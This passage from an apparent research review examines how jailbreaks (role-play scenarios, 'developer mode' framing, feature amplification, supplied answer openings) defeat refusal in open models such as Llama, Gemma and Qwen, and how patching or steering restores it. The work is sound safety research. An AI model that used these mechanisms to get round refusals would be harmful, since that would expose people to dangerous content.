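| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The contrast is about equally strong at the request whether or not the attack works. It is much weaker in both cases where the answer begins, and weakest when the attack works. Results on HarmBench were similar. Most of the studies in the previous section did not compare successful and failed attempts in this way.

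Role play both shrinks the contrast and changes its direction. In Llama, the contrast at the start of the answer was 29% as long with role play as without it, and the cosine similarity between the two contrasts was 0.47. At the request, the contrast was 99% as long and the cosine similarity was 0.81. The shrinking was more consistently related to the outcome than the change in direction. The contrast shrank more for lost refusals in all 20 combinations of model, test set and role-play prompt that allowed a comparison, while the cosine similarity was lower for them in only 13.

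The measurements don't establish that information about harm fails to travel from the request to the answer, as Chowdhury and colleagues' term "safety-relay attenuation" suggests. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change the model's state at the request, and the design of the model therefore guarantees part of the stability there. Some of the groups of requests that the model still refused were also tiny (4 out of 457 for one prompt on Llama), though the gap remained when the researchers used only prompts with at least 20 such requests.

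The researchers then added the missing contrast back at the start of the answer. At the best layer and strength for each prompt, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused 71 to 100% of the AdvBench requests that the models had stopped refusing under role play. But the researchers had built the correction from those same requests and tried many settings to find the best. On Qwen3 14B, where they tried only one strength, the best layer raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for one role-play prompt and by 0.2 for another. Both prompts had weakened the contrast, so restoring it isn't always enough.

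### Undoing one component of role play

The factorial experiment on these role-play prompts showed that the scenario and the closing instructions strengthen each other. To look for this interaction inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the average internal state at the start of the answer with and without each component. They then ran the prompt containing both components and moved the model's state towards the average without one of them. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on requests they had not used to calculate the averages. None of these prompts included a persona.

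| Component undone internally | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |

Undoing the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The Llama figure averages two layers with very different results. At layer 12, the change cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about 1 point at most. At layer 13, it cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 65. The layer 13 change mostly made Llama refuse indiscriminately, although it looks almost completely effective when judged on harmful requests alone.

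Patching gave more detailed results, but only for Llama with one role-play prompt. The researchers copied the outputs of individual modules and attention heads from a run without the component into a run with it, and vice versa. They chose the sites using one set of requests and tested them on 258 others, most of which had appeared earlier in the project.

| Patched output | Component's effect removed | Component's effect inserted |
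|---|---|---|
| Three scenario heads, layer 15 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Whole attention module, layer 15 | −37.2 | +10.9 |
| MLP for closing instructions, layer 10 | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Three heads for closing instructions, layer 12 | −29.5 | +1.2 |

The 56-point effect of the scenario heads is unlikely to be a scoring error, because at least 145 of the 516 labels used to calculate it would have to change for the effect to disappear. Intervening on either of two random groups of three heads from the same layer didn't reduce harmful compliance. Intervening on a third random group reduced it by 37.2 points, but that group included one of the scenario heads, which may account for much of that reduction.

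Replacing the whole attention module restored less refusal than replacing three of its heads, so replacing some of the other heads must reduce refusal. In the screening tests, replacing the MLP output at layer 12 with its scenario-free version raised harmful compliance by 30.5 points. The scenario therefore changes many computations, some in ways that favour refusal. A search that keeps only the patches that restore refusal will miss these changes.

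The asymmetry between removing and inserting suggests that the selected heads contribute substantially to the jailbreak but can't reproduce it alone. The asymmetry reversed when the prompt included a persona. At an MLP in layer 13, removing the scenario's effect lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points, while inserting it raised compliance by 26.7 points. This resembles the redundancy in the factorial experiment, where a third component mattered less once two others were present.

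Unlike the average shifts, the patches on the scenario heads barely changed refusals of harmless requests. This is partly because each patch came from a run of the same request without the scenario, and the model refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests in those runs. The patches also had little room to make the answers worse, because 57.4% of the unpatched answers to harmless requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

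It is still unclear what the heads compute. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Harmful compliance fell by 44 to 59 points when they copied the heads' outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out an activity into prompts that asked it to analyse one. But copying outputs between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, by as much as 25 points, so the heads respond to more than that distinction.

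Patching the MLP in layer 10 had the same effect when the three heads in layer 12 were held at their original values, so the MLP doesn't appear to act through those heads. No other pathway was identified, and it is unresolved whether these patches work by restoring the harm contrast at the start of the answer.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* uses a method called LOCA to explain individual jailbreaks. LOCA compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused to search for a small set of changes inside the model that restore refusal.

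LOCA first matches tokens between two prompts that may have only the request in common. It stretches the shorter prompt by repeating its states. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 40, LOCA matches each state from the plain request to four tokens of the jailbreak. It matches the template tokens one to one.

The method then measures the gap between the model's predictions for the first token of its answer in the two runs. (The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.) LOCA can patch any token along any feature from a sparse autoencoder, so there can be tens of millions of possible patches. Testing each would take far too long, so LOCA estimates their effects:

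estimated change in the gap = slope of the gap along v × (v · s − v · x)

The slope measures how fast the gap changes as the jailbroken state moves along the feature, and the term in brackets is how far the patch would move it. For example, a feature with a slope of −0.5 and a difference of 3 units has an estimated effect of −1.5. Another with a slope of −2 and a difference of 0.5 has an estimated effect of −1, so LOCA would patch the first. This first-order approximation treats the slope as constant over the whole move. On Llama, the estimates agreed well with the actual changes (a correlation of 0.81), except in the earliest layers.

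After each patch, LOCA recalculates the slopes before choosing the next feature. If two features have the same effect, patching the second gains little, but a method that ranks every feature once at the start would choose both. On Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse without the recalculation, and worse again when it averaged slopes over tokens.

On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in early layers. The averages were about 10 for Qwen3 8B and 12 for Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 3 27B, LOCA needed about nine, and only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. Yeo and colleagues designed one of them to find features that affect refusal in general, so the comparison shows only that LOCA suits this task better.

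In one example, LOCA needed only two patches at layer 11 of Llama to stop a jailbreak in which the user told the model it was in a special developer mode. The first patch, at a template token, strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark, weakened a feature that responds to requests for code. A plausible explanation is that the developer framing made the harmful request look like a programming task.

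At layer 3, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak took five patches, which are much harder to interpret. They involved features for generic text, website notices and descriptions of chemical companies, and the last one restored refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions. The study suggests that its interpretation of that last feature is probably wrong. But the results at the two layers also show that different sets of changes can each be enough to restore refusal for one jailbreak, and the method does not establish which set describes what the prompt did.

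Matching tokens at random worked about as well as the original scheme, which makes this problem worse. If a state from almost any part of the plain request works, a successful patch may be adding a general signal found in refused requests rather than correcting what the jailbreak changed at that token. The study similarly suggests that most tokens of a harmful request carry much the same safety information. Patching from a harmless request, or from a different harmful one, would be a useful control. The study also didn't test whether its patches make the model refuse harmless requests in the same wrapper.

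The count of six also depends on a narrow definition of refusal, under which an answer counts if its first token matches that of the original refusal. In 10% of the eligible Llama cases, the refusal and the jailbroken answer already began with the same word. An automated judge confirmed, on full answers to 50 Llama jailbreaks, that LOCA stopped more attacks than the other two methods, but it scored the answers after all 20 patches, not after six.

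### Tracing features from the words of a request

Researchers can also strengthen features to see which ones make answers more harmful, rather than trying to restore refusal. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, using Gemma 2 2B and 265 harmful prompts in 14 categories. They had another language model pick out the harmful ideas in an unsafe answer, then found the prompt tokens whose internal states were most similar to those ideas. At each of the model's 26 layers, they used these tokens to identify groups of features that tend to be active together. They amplified up to three features from a group while the model answered, and a judge rated each answer's harm from 1 to 5.

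Amplification raised the rating in 17.4% of 10,306 tests. Amplifying the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts raised it in 6.0% of tests. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 25. Starting from the single token closest to a harmful idea worked about as well as starting from all the relevant tokens, so one token may be enough to find features that can influence the answer.

Das and colleagues conclude that the features are causally responsible for unsafe behaviour, but they don't report testing random features. Amplifying any three active features might disturb the model enough to raise some ratings. The comparison with harmless rewrites doesn't rule this out, because a disturbed model may be more likely to produce harmful text when the prompt asks for it. Some of the features also aren't obviously related to harm. One group that raised a rating from 1 to 5 involved physical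 appearance, urban development and betrayal between characters, and another that worked well involved weather forecasts and graphics code.

Even with a better control, the experiment would only identify features that make the model less safe when amplified. Jailbreak prompts might not amplify those features. Comparing the features' activations in plain and jailbroken versions of the same request would show whether they do. The effect may also be specific to the small model, since amplifying features in the 9-billion-parameter version changed the ratings of at most a few prompts.

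### Supplied answer openings

Supplying the opening of the model's reply is an unusually clean case because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Kwon tested four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe applied to the model's state at the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model then answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

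The model processes the prompt before it reaches the opening, so this state is exactly the same with and without the attack. The probe shows that the model had a strong harm signal available and complied anyway. With a weaker opening, which the model resisted for 41 of 70 requests, those with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused. The signal therefore still counts for something, and a full-strength opening overrides it. (The probe is less reliable on other kinds of request. Its average score was 0.97 on the test set it came from and 0.49 on unsafe prompts from another.)

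Kwon then tried several ways of restoring refusal in Qwen2.5 1.5B. As controls, Kwon replaced each added vector with a random one of the same length, and each cut in attention with an equal cut in attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Change inside the model | Harmful requests refused | With the control | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm direction added to the response only | 48% | 14% | 12% |
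| Harm direction added everywhere | 58% | – | 40% |
| State from a refusal added early in the response | 74% | 0% | 18% |
| Attention from the early response to the opening cut | 24% | 1% | 4% |

Adding the harm direction everywhere also changes how the model processes a harmless prompt, which probably explains the 40%. Adding it only to the response is more selective but restores refusal less than half the time. Adding it more strongly raised refusals of harmful requests to 74%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones to 28%. Kwon also calculated a direction from the difference between refused and answered harmful requests, but adding it restored no refusals. So a single direction can partly restore refusal here, but none that Kwon tested did so both reliably and selectively.

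The timing of the intervention had a clearer effect. Adding the harm direction over the first half of a short response, including the supplied opening, restored refusal 42% of the time, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it only over the second half restored refusal 6% of the time, even at double strength.

The 74% result comes from adding the average difference between the model's state while it refuses plain requests and its state while it complies under the attack. The state during a refusal presumably also reflects the refusing words the model has already written, so adding the difference may push the model to continue a refusal that the intervention has in effect started. However, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%, and they should have been affected as much if this were the only effect. The effect evidently also depends on something about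 the request. The intervention reverses the outcome but doesn't explain how the attack's opening produced it.

Cutting attention gives more direct evidence about the cause, because it adds no refusal signal and only prevents the early part of the response from attending to the supplied opening. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, while the control left it at 50%. Kwon repeated the test on the base model, which has had no safety training, to find out whether the opening defeats a mechanism that safety training had created. The share fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again made no difference.

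The opening therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, as Wei and colleagues proposed when they described competing objectives. Safety training affects what the model does once the opening's influence weakens, since the trained model then sometimes refuses, while the base model still answers but without the harmful content.

Attention in the early response explains only part of the effect, because the trained model still failed to refuse 76% of the harmful requests with that attention cut. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave nearly the same result as the small one. In the safety-trained 7B model, cutting attention again reduced harmful content but didn't clearly restore refusals.
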